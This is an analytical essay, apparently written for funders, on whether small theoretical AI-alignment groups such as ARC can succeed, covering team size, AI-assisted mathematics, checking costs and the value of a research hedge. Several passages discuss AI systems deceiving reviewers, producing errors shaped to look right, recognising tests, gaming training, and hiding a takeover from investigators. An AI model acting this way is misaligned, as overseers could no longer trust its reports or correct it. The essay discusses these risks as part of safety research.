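These groups have produced one elegant theorem about reasoning, some good estimates for random networks, and a useful way to measure trained networks. They have not produced a method for aligning superintelligence. We would expect this record if the research has a minimum scale, but also if the problem is too hard for any number of people or if these groups chose the wrong approaches.

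Suppose three explanations for the groups' limited output start out equally likely: they had too few people, the problem is too hard, or their approaches are wrong. Assume the chance of having this little to show by now was 90 percent under the first explanation and 95 percent under each of the other two. The record then lowers the probability of "too few people" only from 33 percent to 32 percent.

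If being small seriously hinders a group, small groups should produce less per person than larger ones. Arb Research gives rough staff numbers for several theoretical agendas and lists some of their outputs.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Outputs listed | Outputs per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| ARC-style explanations | 1–10 | 5 | 0.5–5 |
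| Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 | 4 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Learning dynamics, including Timaeus | 10–50 | 14 | 0.3–1.4 |

The smallest agendas don't seem less productive than the larger ones. But the reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda, their staff estimates are very wide, and many papers may be worth less than one important theorem. The table is some evidence that three people can produce useful work, but little evidence about whether they can solve alignment.

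Watching what happens when a group grows would be more informative. Suppose there is a 33 percent chance that a group is short of people, and it then doubles in size. Suppose also that its progress has a 60 percent chance of more than doubling if it was short of people, and a 10 percent chance if it wasn't. If its progress does more than double, the probability that it was short of people rises to 75 percent. If not, the probability falls to 18 percent. The group would have to choose its measure of progress beforehand, since twice as many people will almost always write more papers. ARC could use its list of unsolved cases: deep random networks, then AlgZoo, then larger trained models.

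Before hiring anyone, a funder can also ask what the research would achieve if it succeeded completely. The contest team tested this by giving the formula method perfect information, and found that it still wouldn't win. MIRI's reviewers considered a similar question in 2016, and most doubted that solving its problems would be crucial for safety. If complete success would achieve little, the approach is wrong and more people won't help. More people probably will help if success would achieve a lot and the group has a long list of clear problems that nobody has time for. ARC seems to be in that position with its estimators, though not yet with trained networks.

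Comparing several groups' results on the same problem would help to separate a hard problem from a bad approach. If ARC can't explain AlgZoo but another group can, ARC probably chose the wrong method. If several well-staffed groups using different methods all fail, the problem is probably hard. Christiano doesn't think current interpretability methods can explain any of the AlgZoo models either, which is slight evidence that the problem is hard.

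Resolution may provide the best test of whether theoretical alignment research has a minimum scale. The theorists on its agent foundations team already have years of published work, and they now have dozens of colleagues, more money and engineers nearby. If they start solving problems that had blocked them for years, that would be evidence that their old surroundings were too small. But they will also have much better AI assistants than before, which could also explain the progress.

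## Does AI assistance lower the minimum scale?

A theorist with a strong AI model can now do some work that used to take several specialists. If this is true of alignment research, ten theorists in 2026 may get as much done as a much larger group could in 2016. But the best models are expensive to run, AI companies keep some of them private, and somebody has to check the models' output.

### One researcher and a signature scheme

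A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. A large enough quantum computer would break most of the signature schemes in use today, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for replacements. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review when a researcher at Anthropic attacked it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released.

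According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, the regular grids of points that HAWK relies on. A group of AI agents read the literature, proposed ideas and tested them. Cryptographers had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but didn't know whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, and another then made it work. The researcher mostly managed the project, for example by advising the agents on how to keep track of their ideas.

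The attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had thought. The project took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. At ARC's midpoint cost of $350,000 a year, a researcher costs less than $7,000 a week, about a fifteenth of what the computing cost.

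One reason to expect a minimum scale is that a field needs many kinds of specialist. The HAWK researcher managed without a lattice expert, which is good news for small groups.

### A mathematician and a team of agents

Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this rule fails in some larger number systems. If we allow √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits any further. An object called the class group measures how badly the rule fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistical patterns in class groups. One prediction is that in systems built from the square root of a negative number, the class group has on average exactly 2 elements that cancel out when you combine five copies of the same element. Mathematicians had proved the matching result for three copies in 1971, but for five they couldn't even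 show that the average stays below a fixed limit.

Google DeepMind posted a 191-page proof in December 2026. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) credits the proof to Cogentic, a system of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Cogentic has agents try several approaches at once and has other agents look for errors in their drafts. It keeps any correct parts of drafts that fail. The agents first found a limit that grows very slowly, then a fixed limit, and finally the exact value.

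Pagano was the only outside mathematician involved, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). After the agents finished the proof, Pagano worked out its central idea, extended that idea to every odd prime and gave it back to the agents. They used it to prove further results, some of which fill a second, 70-page paper.

However, the project involved more people than one mathematician. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) places the work in a DeepMind programme led by Thang Luong, and other Google staff built Cogentic. The project shows that such a result can need very few mathematicians, but we can't tell how little money it can need, because neither Radar Digital nor 新智元 gives a figure for the computing.

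Other results from 2026 also needed few people. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the mathematician Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. In *Classification of torsion of elliptic curves over sextic fields* (2026), a lone author describes using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to produce almost all the mathematics in the first version of a proof. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the proof and drafted the paper, which the author then checked line by line and mostly rewrote. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old who solved combinatorial conjectures with an AI pipeline she ran from a laptop.

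### Why automation might favour large organisations

Resolution's founders draw the opposite lesson about scale. One of their reasons for building a large organisation is that they think automating alignment research takes engineers, huge numbers of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and enough security to get access to unreleased models. Resolution originally aimed to raise $100–150 million and planned to seek at least ten times as much if its early work succeeded. Its grant announcement includes money for tokens and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs.

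Some AI results have used far more computing than a small nonprofit could buy. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that the effort used 10,000 agents. If they all ran for the full 88 hours, that was 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. The result was for fluid-flow equations with an added force, a version that *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes as much easier than the prize problem.

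Access can be a problem even when the computing is cheap. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open mathematical problems, and the tokens cost about $2,000. But Vidmar (2026) points out in *The check ran. It was not looking there* that nobody outside the company could run the model. The HAWK and Cohen–Lenstra results also came from companies using their own unreleased models. A group without access couldn't have repeated that work at the time, however much money it had.

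Small groups can still do a lot with publicly available models. Google (2026) reports that teams of agents in its Antigravity software, running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. If the strongest models reach the public six months late, a group that waits for them loses a quarter of its remaining time if superintelligence is two years away, but only a thirtieth if it is fifteen years away. Resolution's argument about security is therefore strongest for people who expect superintelligence soon.

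### A proof checker can't choose the definition

AI may help alignment theorists less than it helps mathematicians, because alignment theorists often don't know exactly what they should prove. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They think that AI models could eventually learn this kind of judgement, but that the best human researchers have more of it for now.

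Checking the logic of a proof takes much less human work than it used to. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of that theorem in about eleven days. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement being proved means what people think it means.

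Suppose a theorist defines a safe AI system as one that never does anything a human reviewer would reject. An AI assistant might prove that some training method produces systems that meet this definition, and Lean might accept the proof. But a system that always deceives the reviewer would also meet the definition, so the theorem would be correct and the system could still be dangerous.

Physicists faced a milder version of this problem in 2026. OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. Five experts then had to check whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues report that the first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that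 the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's work passed. Alignment theorists couldn't do the same for safety, because they have no standard definition to compare a new one with.

AI could still help them choose. RESI plans to use agents to stress-test definitions, which could mean searching for systems that satisfy a definition but are plainly unsafe. An agent might quickly find the deceptive system described above. Finding such counterexamples quickly would be especially useful in worst-case theory. But if an agent finds no counterexample, the definition may still be wrong, and people would have to judge the less obvious counterexamples themselves.

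### How much did the AI results rely on earlier work?

The Yang–Mills committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. This matters for scale as well as fairness, because the few people who direct an AI system may depend on a much larger field, as the founders of earlier theories did.

The attack on HAWK is a similar case. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by a cryptographer, describes it as an extension of well-known tools rather than fundamentally new mathematics. The agents applied those tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. In the Cohen–Lenstra proof, they built on a geometric method developed by Manjul Bhargava.

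Mathematicians had also written down very many precise questions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, drawn from about 4,000 attempted problems. To use AI in the same way, an alignment theorist would first need a long list of well-stated problems. ARC has some for its estimators, but much of alignment theory lacks them.

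On the other hand, AI may be unusually good at finding useful work in distant fields. The Cohen–Lenstra agents also used homogeneous dynamics, the study of motion on spaces of lattices, which number theorists rarely apply to this kind of problem. If the mathematics that alignment needs already exists, an AI assistant could point researchers to it, as Grossmann pointed Einstein to Riemannian geometry. A small group might then be able to draw on a large literature without hiring an expert in every part of it.

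### Errors that nobody notices

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed warning about automated alignment research. The warning comes partly from two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, who worked with Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute before Resolution launched. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next generation of agents is safe. It argues that this plan could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work.

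Their argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the ones that people are systematically bad at judging.

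One such task is deciding how much we can learn from a test about the behaviour we care about. Because researchers can't safely test a superintelligence, they have to study substitutes, such as weaker models or tests of honesty. Another is combining pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that a shared flawed assumption invalidates them all, the chance is at least 5 percent.

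Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI agents to be harder to catch, because training rewards agents for work that looks right to people and the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss. Agents may also make errors that no human would, or use arguments that no human can follow. Later experiments eventually expose mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

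Theorists could reply that proofs are precise. Resolution argues that theory makes automation safer, because a result has to survive both a proof and an experiment. If each check independently let through 20 percent of false results, the two together would let through 4 percent. That is an advantage over relying on experiments alone, but the proof and the experiment could still share the same bad definition. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic about experimental work, because much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. On this view, automation may help experimentalists more than theorists who are still looking for concepts.

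### How many people does checking take?

Anthropic's second result from the same project shows that checking can become the bottleneck. AES is a widely used cipher that scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and cryptographers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds. Claude found a faster attack on a seven-round version in about a week, again for about $100,000. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. They weren't experts in cryptography, and the team spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the claim and write the paper.

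So one week of AI work created up to eight weeks of human work. At that rate, a system that found one such result every week could keep eight people busy checking, leaving a group of ten little time for anything else. Experts would be faster, and some results are much easier to check. For HAWK, people could run the attack and see whether it recovered a key. But a theorist who uses AI instead of hiring a specialist may still need one to check its answers. The elliptic curve paper's sole author still has AI-generated proofs of further cases to understand and verify.

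AI reviewers can do some of this work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that an AI verifier found significant mistakes in all eleven OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, although OpenAI's own models had missed them. But several copies of one model are not as good as several independent reviewers. In the earlier example of readers checking a proof, five independent readers had a 17 percent chance of all missing a flaw. Five copies that always missed the same flaws would have a 70 percent chance, the same as one reader. Resolution plans to have models check their work against models from another family, which should make their errors less alike.

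### Fewer people, but perhaps more money

Theoretical alignment research could have both a minimum number of people and a minimum budget, and AI may lower the first while raising the second. Suppose ten theorists are just enough without AI, and four are enough with it. The table uses ARC's midpoint cost per researcher and the illustrative $2 million secure facility from earlier.

| Group | Staff | Computing | Secure facility | Total per year |
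|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten theorists without AI | $3.5 million | None | None | $3.5 million |
| Four theorists, $100,000 of AI each | $1.4 million | $0.4 million | None | $1.8 million |
| Four theorists, $1 million of AI each | $1.4 million | $4 million | None | $5.4 million |
| Four theorists, $1 million of AI each, with secure access | $1.4 million | $4 million | $2 million | $7.4 million |

In this example, AI lowers the minimum budget only if each theorist uses less than $525,000 of computing a year. That amount would pay for about five projects the size of the HAWK attack. Lower computing prices would help, though a group might respond by running more agents.

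ARC's plans are closer to the cheaper end. Its researchers already use AI heavily for technical work, and *Returning to ARC* advertises for an automation lead to build better tools and secure access to models and computing. One such hire would be a large addition to ARC's research staff of five, but a small one at Resolution. ARC's work on estimators should suit AI well because the results are easy to check. Christiano is less optimistic about conceptual work. He warns that AI systems may keep producing "slop" that looks good in the short term, and he doubts that people could quickly understand and trust AI solutions to unfamiliar problems in a crisis. That is one of his reasons for paying people to think about those problems now.

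RESI intends to use agents at every stage, from suggesting ideas to writing proofs and turning them into experiments. Resolution expects to begin with more ordinary tools, such as shared prompts and software for testing results, and to have people and models build up large pieces of work together. Its founders say they aren't confident that automation will succeed in time.

A group with $3.5 million a year could afford four theorists and the secure facility, but it would then have only $100,000 left for computing, about the price of one attack on HAWK.

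## How should a hedge of a few million dollars a year be judged?

At ARC's midpoint cost, $3.5 million a year pays for about ten theorists, if they spend little on computing. Nobody knows which success curve alignment theory follows, so a funder has to weigh the curves by how likely each one seems. Ten researchers working alone get 22 percent of the best attainable chance of success on the illustrative concave curve and 0.4 percent on the S-shaped one. If the two curves are equally likely, the expected share is about 11 percent.

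So a 50 percent chance that there is a minimum scale halves the value of the hedge. A funder would have to be about 92 percent sure of the S-shaped curve for the value to fall by nine-tenths.

### Alone or in a larger field?

The same ten people could instead join 40 others. That would raise the field's chance from 63 to 71 percent of the best attainable chance on the concave curve, a gain of 8 points, and from 50 to 71 percent on the S-shaped curve, a gain of 21 points. The table gives gains in these points and shows how the better choice changes with a funder's confidence in the S-shaped curve.

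| Probability of the S-shaped curve | Gain from ten alone | Gain from ten added to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.1 | 8.1 |
| 25% | 16.7 | 11.3 |
| 50% | 11.3 | 14.5 |
| 75% | 5.8 | 17.7 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 20.9 |

The two options are equally good at about 40 percent. Someone who firmly believes in critical mass should therefore pool money with a larger effort. They have no reason to abandon the area, because adding ten people to a field of 40 is worth more on the S-shaped curve than on the concave one. Someone who believes in the concave curve should look for a neglected direction.

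That comparison assumes that the neglected direction would be as promising as the larger field if both had unlimited staff. If it is half as promising, joining the field is better for anyone who gives the S-shaped curve more than a 12 percent chance. Even someone who firmly believes in the concave curve should join the field if the neglected direction is less than 37 percent as promising.

The size of the larger effort matters too.

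| Researchers already there | Gain on the concave curve | Gain on the S-shaped curve | Gain at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.5 | 1.9 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 13.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 |
| 40 | 8.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| 60 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Ten more people help most in a middle-sized effort. On either curve, a small donor could do more good elsewhere if Resolution gets close to 60 researchers. If ARC's programme has to succeed without help from other groups, adding ten people to its staff of five gains only 2 points on the S-shaped curve. If its results can fill gaps in other groups' work, the relevant starting size is closer to the whole field's 20 or more theorists, and the gain is about 18 points.

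CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, has already pooled money in this way. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that it put $1 million into the UK-led Alignment Project, where four new Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year. But even within a shared fund, these projects are still four small hedges, not parts of one solution, if they neither use the other grantees' results nor supply anything the others need.

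Donors who believe in increasing returns could also hold a lottery. Eight funders with $3.5 million each could draw lots for the right to spend all $28 million, enough for 80 theorists. On the S-shaped curve, a one-in-eight chance of funding 80 people is worth 11.8 points, compared with 0.4 for funding ten. On the concave curve, it is worth 10.8 points, compared with 22.1 for funding ten. The lottery is better for anyone who thinks the S-shaped curve is more likely than not.

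James Evans, a co-author of the 2019 study of team size and disruption, gives the opposite advice. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, he urges funders to "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and back many small, largely disconnected efforts. Suppose there are eight unrelated approaches, each with a 10 percent chance of success given unlimited staff. If eight groups of ten each take a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 16 percent on the concave curve and 0.3 percent on the S-shaped curve. If all 80 people work on a single approach, the chance is 9 percent on either curve. Evans's advice is good if research follows the concave curve, but the disputed 2019 study can't show that it does.

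### What if nobody knows how hard the problem is?

Both curves use 40 people as the relevant scale. If the relevant scale is 400, ten people get only 2.5 percent of the best attainable chance on the concave curve and almost nothing on the S-shaped one. A funder who has no idea whether the scale is 40 or 400 needs a way to average over the possibilities.

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts with the harshest kind of threshold. It supposes that a problem stays completely unsolved until total effort reaches some amount, and is completely solved after that. If people don't know that amount even to within a factor of ten, it suggests treating each doubling of the amount as equally likely to contain the answer. The chance of success after an effort z is then

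ln(z/x)/ln(y/x),

where x is the smallest plausible difficulty and y the largest.

Suppose a problem in alignment theory could take anything from 20 to 20,000 person-years, and each doubling of effort in that range adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Ten theorists working for five years have a 13 percent chance, and eighty have a 43 percent chance. The smaller group has nearly a third of the larger group's chance with an eighth of the people, even though the problem has a sharp threshold. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends this reasoning from a single problem to a field of problems.

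Past failures make a problem look harder. If researchers have already spent 300 person-years on one approach without solving the problem, the next 50 have about a 4 percent chance of success, while 50 spent on an untouched approach with the same range of difficulty have a 13 percent chance. This favours neglected approaches. If either approach might be impossible, the funder should multiply its estimate of success by the chance that the approach is possible.

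The averaging doesn't work when part of the job has a known size. If any solution needs 200 person-years of engineering, the first 50 have no chance of producing one. The model also counts only total effort, so ten people working for eight years do as well as eighty working for one. This leaves out deadlines and the benefit of having colleagues at the same time. A funder who thinks alignment needs many theorists in frequent contact therefore still has reason for pessimism.

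### What do Christiano's estimates imply?

ARC is an obvious candidate for this kind of hedge. In *Returning to ARC*, its director, Christiano, estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods break down and about a 10 percent chance that ARC succeeds. He estimates that ARC would cut takeover risk overall from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

He uses "break down" to mean that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. ARC's most ambitious goals are to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, to do this for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about a model's behaviour that no feasible amount of testing could settle.

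Christiano leaves much of the calculation unstated. A 25 percent chance of breakdown and a 10 percent chance of success give a 2.5 percent chance of both, so the remaining factors have to multiply to about 16 percent to produce a reduction of 0.4 percentage points. They could be, for example, a 50 percent chance of takeover if existing methods break down, a two-thirds cut in that risk if ARC succeeds, and a half share of the credit for the work ARC does now. He describes the last two only in words, as "a lot" and "significantly". The table changes one input at a time.

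| Input | Reduction in takeover risk |
|---|---|
| Example above | 0.42 points |
| 20% chance of breakdown | 0.33 points |
| 30% chance of breakdown | 0.50 points |
| 90% chance of breakdown | 1.5 points |
| 5% chance that ARC succeeds | 0.21 points |
| 1% chance that ARC succeeds | 0.04 points |
| A tenth of the credit for work done now | 0.08 points |

The 5 percent row shows the result if the original 10 percent was based on assuming the concave curve, but the S-shaped curve is equally likely.

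ARC's chance of success is the most important input, because well-informed people could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten. Varying the chance of breakdown within Christiano's own range changes the answer much less, but some people would go far outside that range. One commenter replied that no alignment technique now in use has a realistic chance of scaling further, and that most of what developers call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning on examples of good behaviour. Someone with that view would value the hedge several times more than Christiano does, unless they also thought ARC's approach was hopeless.

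Ten researchers for three years would cost $10.5 million. If they cut takeover risk by Christiano's figure of 0.4 percentage points, each point would cost about $26 million. To match that rate, the firm part of Resolution's grant would have to cut the risk by about 4 points. If ARC's chance of success is 1 percent instead of 10, each point costs about $260 million, and Resolution would need to cut the risk by only 0.4 points.

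Even on the pessimistic figure, the hedge looks like a bargain in absolute terms. If a takeover killed all 8 billion people, reducing its probability by 0.04 percentage points would save 3.2 million lives on average, at about $3 each. But almost any AI safety project with some chance of working would look good by this calculation, so it doesn't help a funder choose between them. It is more useful to compare the hedge with what another safety group would do with the same $10.5 million.

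Short timelines also make the 10 percent harder to reach. In November, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that superintelligence had about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers didn't slow down. If ARC has almost no hope of finishing in that case, it needs a 15 percent chance in the other two-thirds for the total to reach 10 percent. His forecasts are very wide, however. He writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that fully automating AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

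### Is the hedge a form of insurance?

A homeowner with fire insurance expects to be paid if the house burns down, but on Christiano's numbers, a donor who funds ARC would have about a 10 percent chance of getting anything for the money if existing methods fail. Christiano himself uses the phrase "backup plan".

The hedge is still like insurance in one way, which is that it is most valuable when the favoured approach fails. This requires that whatever breaks existing methods doesn't also break ARC's. Suppose ARC has a 10 percent chance of success overall, but only 4 percent if existing methods break down and 12 percent if they don't. If the chance of breakdown is 25 percent, the chance that existing methods break down and ARC succeeds is 1 percent, compared with 2.5 percent if the two were independent. ARC would then succeed mostly in cases where existing methods would have worked anyway.

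Whether ARC passes this test depends on the cause of the breakdown. If powerful models always ended up pursuing whatever training rewards, techniques that shape how models generalise would fail, but Christiano thinks ARC's methods would probably still work. A commenter suggested that ARC's own work was one of those techniques. Christiano agreed that this was fair, but said ARC would accept much larger changes to training to get the generalisation it wants.

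If AI companies reach superintelligence next year, existing methods may fail because nobody had time to apply them properly, and ARC probably won't have finished its research either. The hedge is therefore a long shot for a funder who mainly fears a very fast takeoff. It is better described as insurance for a funder who expects superintelligence to take several more years and fears that training will reliably produce models that game it.

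The hedge must also be in place before it is needed. Christiano thinks that if existing methods visibly break down, people could probably delay AI by months or years, but not decades, and that a delay of four years is less likely than not. Researchers would spend much of that time dealing with immediate threats. AI assistants could help, but even many capable assistants would struggle to divide a hard problem among themselves in a few months. Theorists could make better use of such a delay if they had done more of the thinking beforehand.

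### What does the money buy if the research doesn't succeed?

Some of the money pays for training people. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* describes projects for trainees at MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, supervised by ARC's staff. Trainees might design a way to estimate a network's average output, or look for counterexamples to someone else's proposal. Finding counterexamples seems particularly good training for a theorist, because the skill is useful even if ARC abandons its current approach. Waldinger's evidence on doctoral students suggests that good supervision has larger effects than extra colleagues.

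A hedge can also turn a vague worry into a problem that outsiders can work on. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to know, for example, whether a very intelligent system would undermine human control in some unusual situation (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Tests may not reveal this, because the system might recognise that it is being tested. ARC turned a small part of that question into a contest about random networks, and hundreds of people entered. Their work will survive even if ARC closes, though nobody can yet tell whether any of it will help with the original question.

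Early evidence of failure is valuable if somebody acts on it. If ARC learns within a year that its approach won't work, as Christiano thinks it might, a donor could move the money, and other theorists would know to avoid the same approach.

Early evidence of success would let a funder expand the work. Suppose an approach has a 10 percent chance of being workable and would cost $50 million to pursue at full size. Funding ten such approaches immediately would cost $500 million and produce one workable approach on average. Now suppose a ten-person group first tests each approach for a year, at a cost of $3.5 million, and that 80 percent of workable approaches and 10 percent of unworkable ones pass. About 17 percent of all approaches would pass, and 47 percent of those would be workable. If the funder expanded only those that passed, average spending per approach would fall to $12 million, and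 the cost per workable approach would fall to $150 million.

But some approaches that pass will come too late. The last column of the table assumes that Christiano's estimate for the next year, a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives, holds for every year of the test.

| Length of test | Average spending per approach | Cost per workable approach | Cost after allowing for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
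| No test | $50 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 year | $12 million | $150 million | $225 million |
| 2 years | $15.5 million | $194 million | $436 million |
| 3 years | $19 million | $238 million | $802 million |

The full-size programme also takes time, but under this assumption its duration reduces the chances in every row by the same proportion. A one-year test is well worth running, a two-year test is barely worthwhile, and a three-year test is worse than not testing. The table does not account for longer tests usually being more accurate, but they would have to be much more accurate to make up for the delay.

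Cheap tests suit a funder who is short of money. A funder with $50 million ready but little time might reasonably skip the test, because funding the approach immediately gives a 10 percent chance of backing a workable one, compared with 5.3 percent after a year's delay for testing. This is the best argument against starting small, and Resolution's founders are acting on something like it.

Expansion also depends on larger funding being available later. Much of that money may come from AI wealth, so, as Stan points out, funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies would rise and fall with those companies' valuations. A small funder whose wealth comes from elsewhere could keep a group running through a bad year. If the larger funding does come, it could come quickly. Resolution's founders say they received their grant six weeks after their first conversation with Coefficient Giving. Training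 an experienced theorist takes much longer, so the option to expand is most valuable if the hedge has already produced people who could lead new teams.

### Could a small hedge do harm?

False comfort could lead developers or governments to take more risks because they believe theorists are working on a solution. Christiano estimates that ARC reduces takeover risk by 2 percent of its starting value, from 20 to 19.6 percent. If this extra risk-taking raised takeover risk by the same proportion, the benefit would disappear.

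Ten theorists are unlikely to have this effect merely by existing. AI companies have stronger reasons to hurry, and ARC is open about how little it can explain so far. The danger would grow if ARC announced a result that looked like a solution.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two ways in which research can fail to align the next AI system. Researchers may find no solution and know it, or they may believe they have a solution when they don't. A funder can accept a hedge that fails in the first way, but the second is much worse because the error is hidden. Bowkis and colleagues point out that 19th-century physicists kept their mistaken theory of the ether until experiments and then special relativity forced them to give it up. Developers may not get a similar chance to correct a mistake about superintelligence.

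ARC's own plan shows how such an error could arise. Christiano hopes an estimator will eventually be able to give the probability that people investigating an incident would see something horribly wrong. This estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, but it would stay low if the model could hide the takeover from investigators. Christiano acknowledges this gap and thinks closing it will take philosophical work that ARC has not finished. Until then, a low estimate would be good evidence only against a clumsy takeover.

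One commenter on his post doubted that the gap can be closed. The commenter argued that whether an AI acted as its user intended depends on what the user meant, what they misunderstood and who else the action affected, none of which is in the network's weights. Theorists, in the commenter's view, tend to replace intention with something they can define, such as a reward function or a catastrophe detector, and then prove things about the replacement. The commenter still thought that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system read data it shouldn't have. A funder can reduce the risk of false comfort by asking for results about these narrower properties, with a statement of which behaviour each result covers and leaves out.

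A more immediate problem is that the ten theorists may already work in the field. The earlier gains assumed that they were new to it. Suppose they leave a field of 40 to start a separate group. On the concave curve, the field loses 10 points and the new group gains 22, so the move is worthwhile. On the S-shaped curve, the field loses 26 points and the new group gains 0.4. If the two curves are equally likely, the move loses about 7 points on average.

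So a hedge that would be worth 11 points if staffed with new people does net harm if all its staff are taken from colleagues who needed them. A funder who gives the S-shaped curve more than about a 31 percent chance should avoid paying theorists to switch groups, unless the new direction is clearly more promising. Recruiting from complexity theory, statistical physics or pure mathematics would be better. ARC's estimator work, which Winer would divide among academics from different fields, is well suited to such recruits.

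### What could a funder check each year?

The funder and the group should agree on the checks before the money arrives, because almost any group can find something encouraging to report after twelve months. For ARC, a good check would compare its formulas with running the network on a similar number of inputs, as AIcrowd's public contest did. The funder and ARC should also fix the width and depth of the networks in advance, since the contest showed that changing them can change which method wins.

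Success on random networks should count for less every year. By the second year, a funder would want some progress on trained networks, starting with AlgZoo. The funder would also want to know whether anyone is working on the mathematical definition of good behaviour that ARC's plan requires, because without it ARC could build excellent estimators but have no safety-related quantity to apply them to.

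Agent foundations groups don't have a score like this. A funder could instead ask them which definitions they abandoned during the year and why, whether an outsider has found a counterexample, and whether another group has used one of their results. A group that has abandoned none may not be testing its ideas very hard. Someone outside the group should answer at least some of these questions, since MIRI and its reviewers disagreed so much about the same work.

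The people are easier to track. The funder can count how many trainees still work on theory a year later, and how many theorists came from other fields rather than from other alignment groups.

Some of the most important evidence about the hedge's value will come from outside the research it funds. The hedge is less likely to be needed if AI companies' existing methods keep working on much stronger models. It becomes more valuable if those methods start to fail in ways that more effort can't fix, even in a year when its theorists make little progress.

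The funder should also decide beforehand what a failed check would mean. In the earlier example, failing the one-year test lowers an approach's chance of being workable from 10 percent to 2.4 percent. Unless the group can explain why the test was unfair, the funder should probably spend the next $3.5 million on a different approach and offer to keep paying the best people while they look for one.
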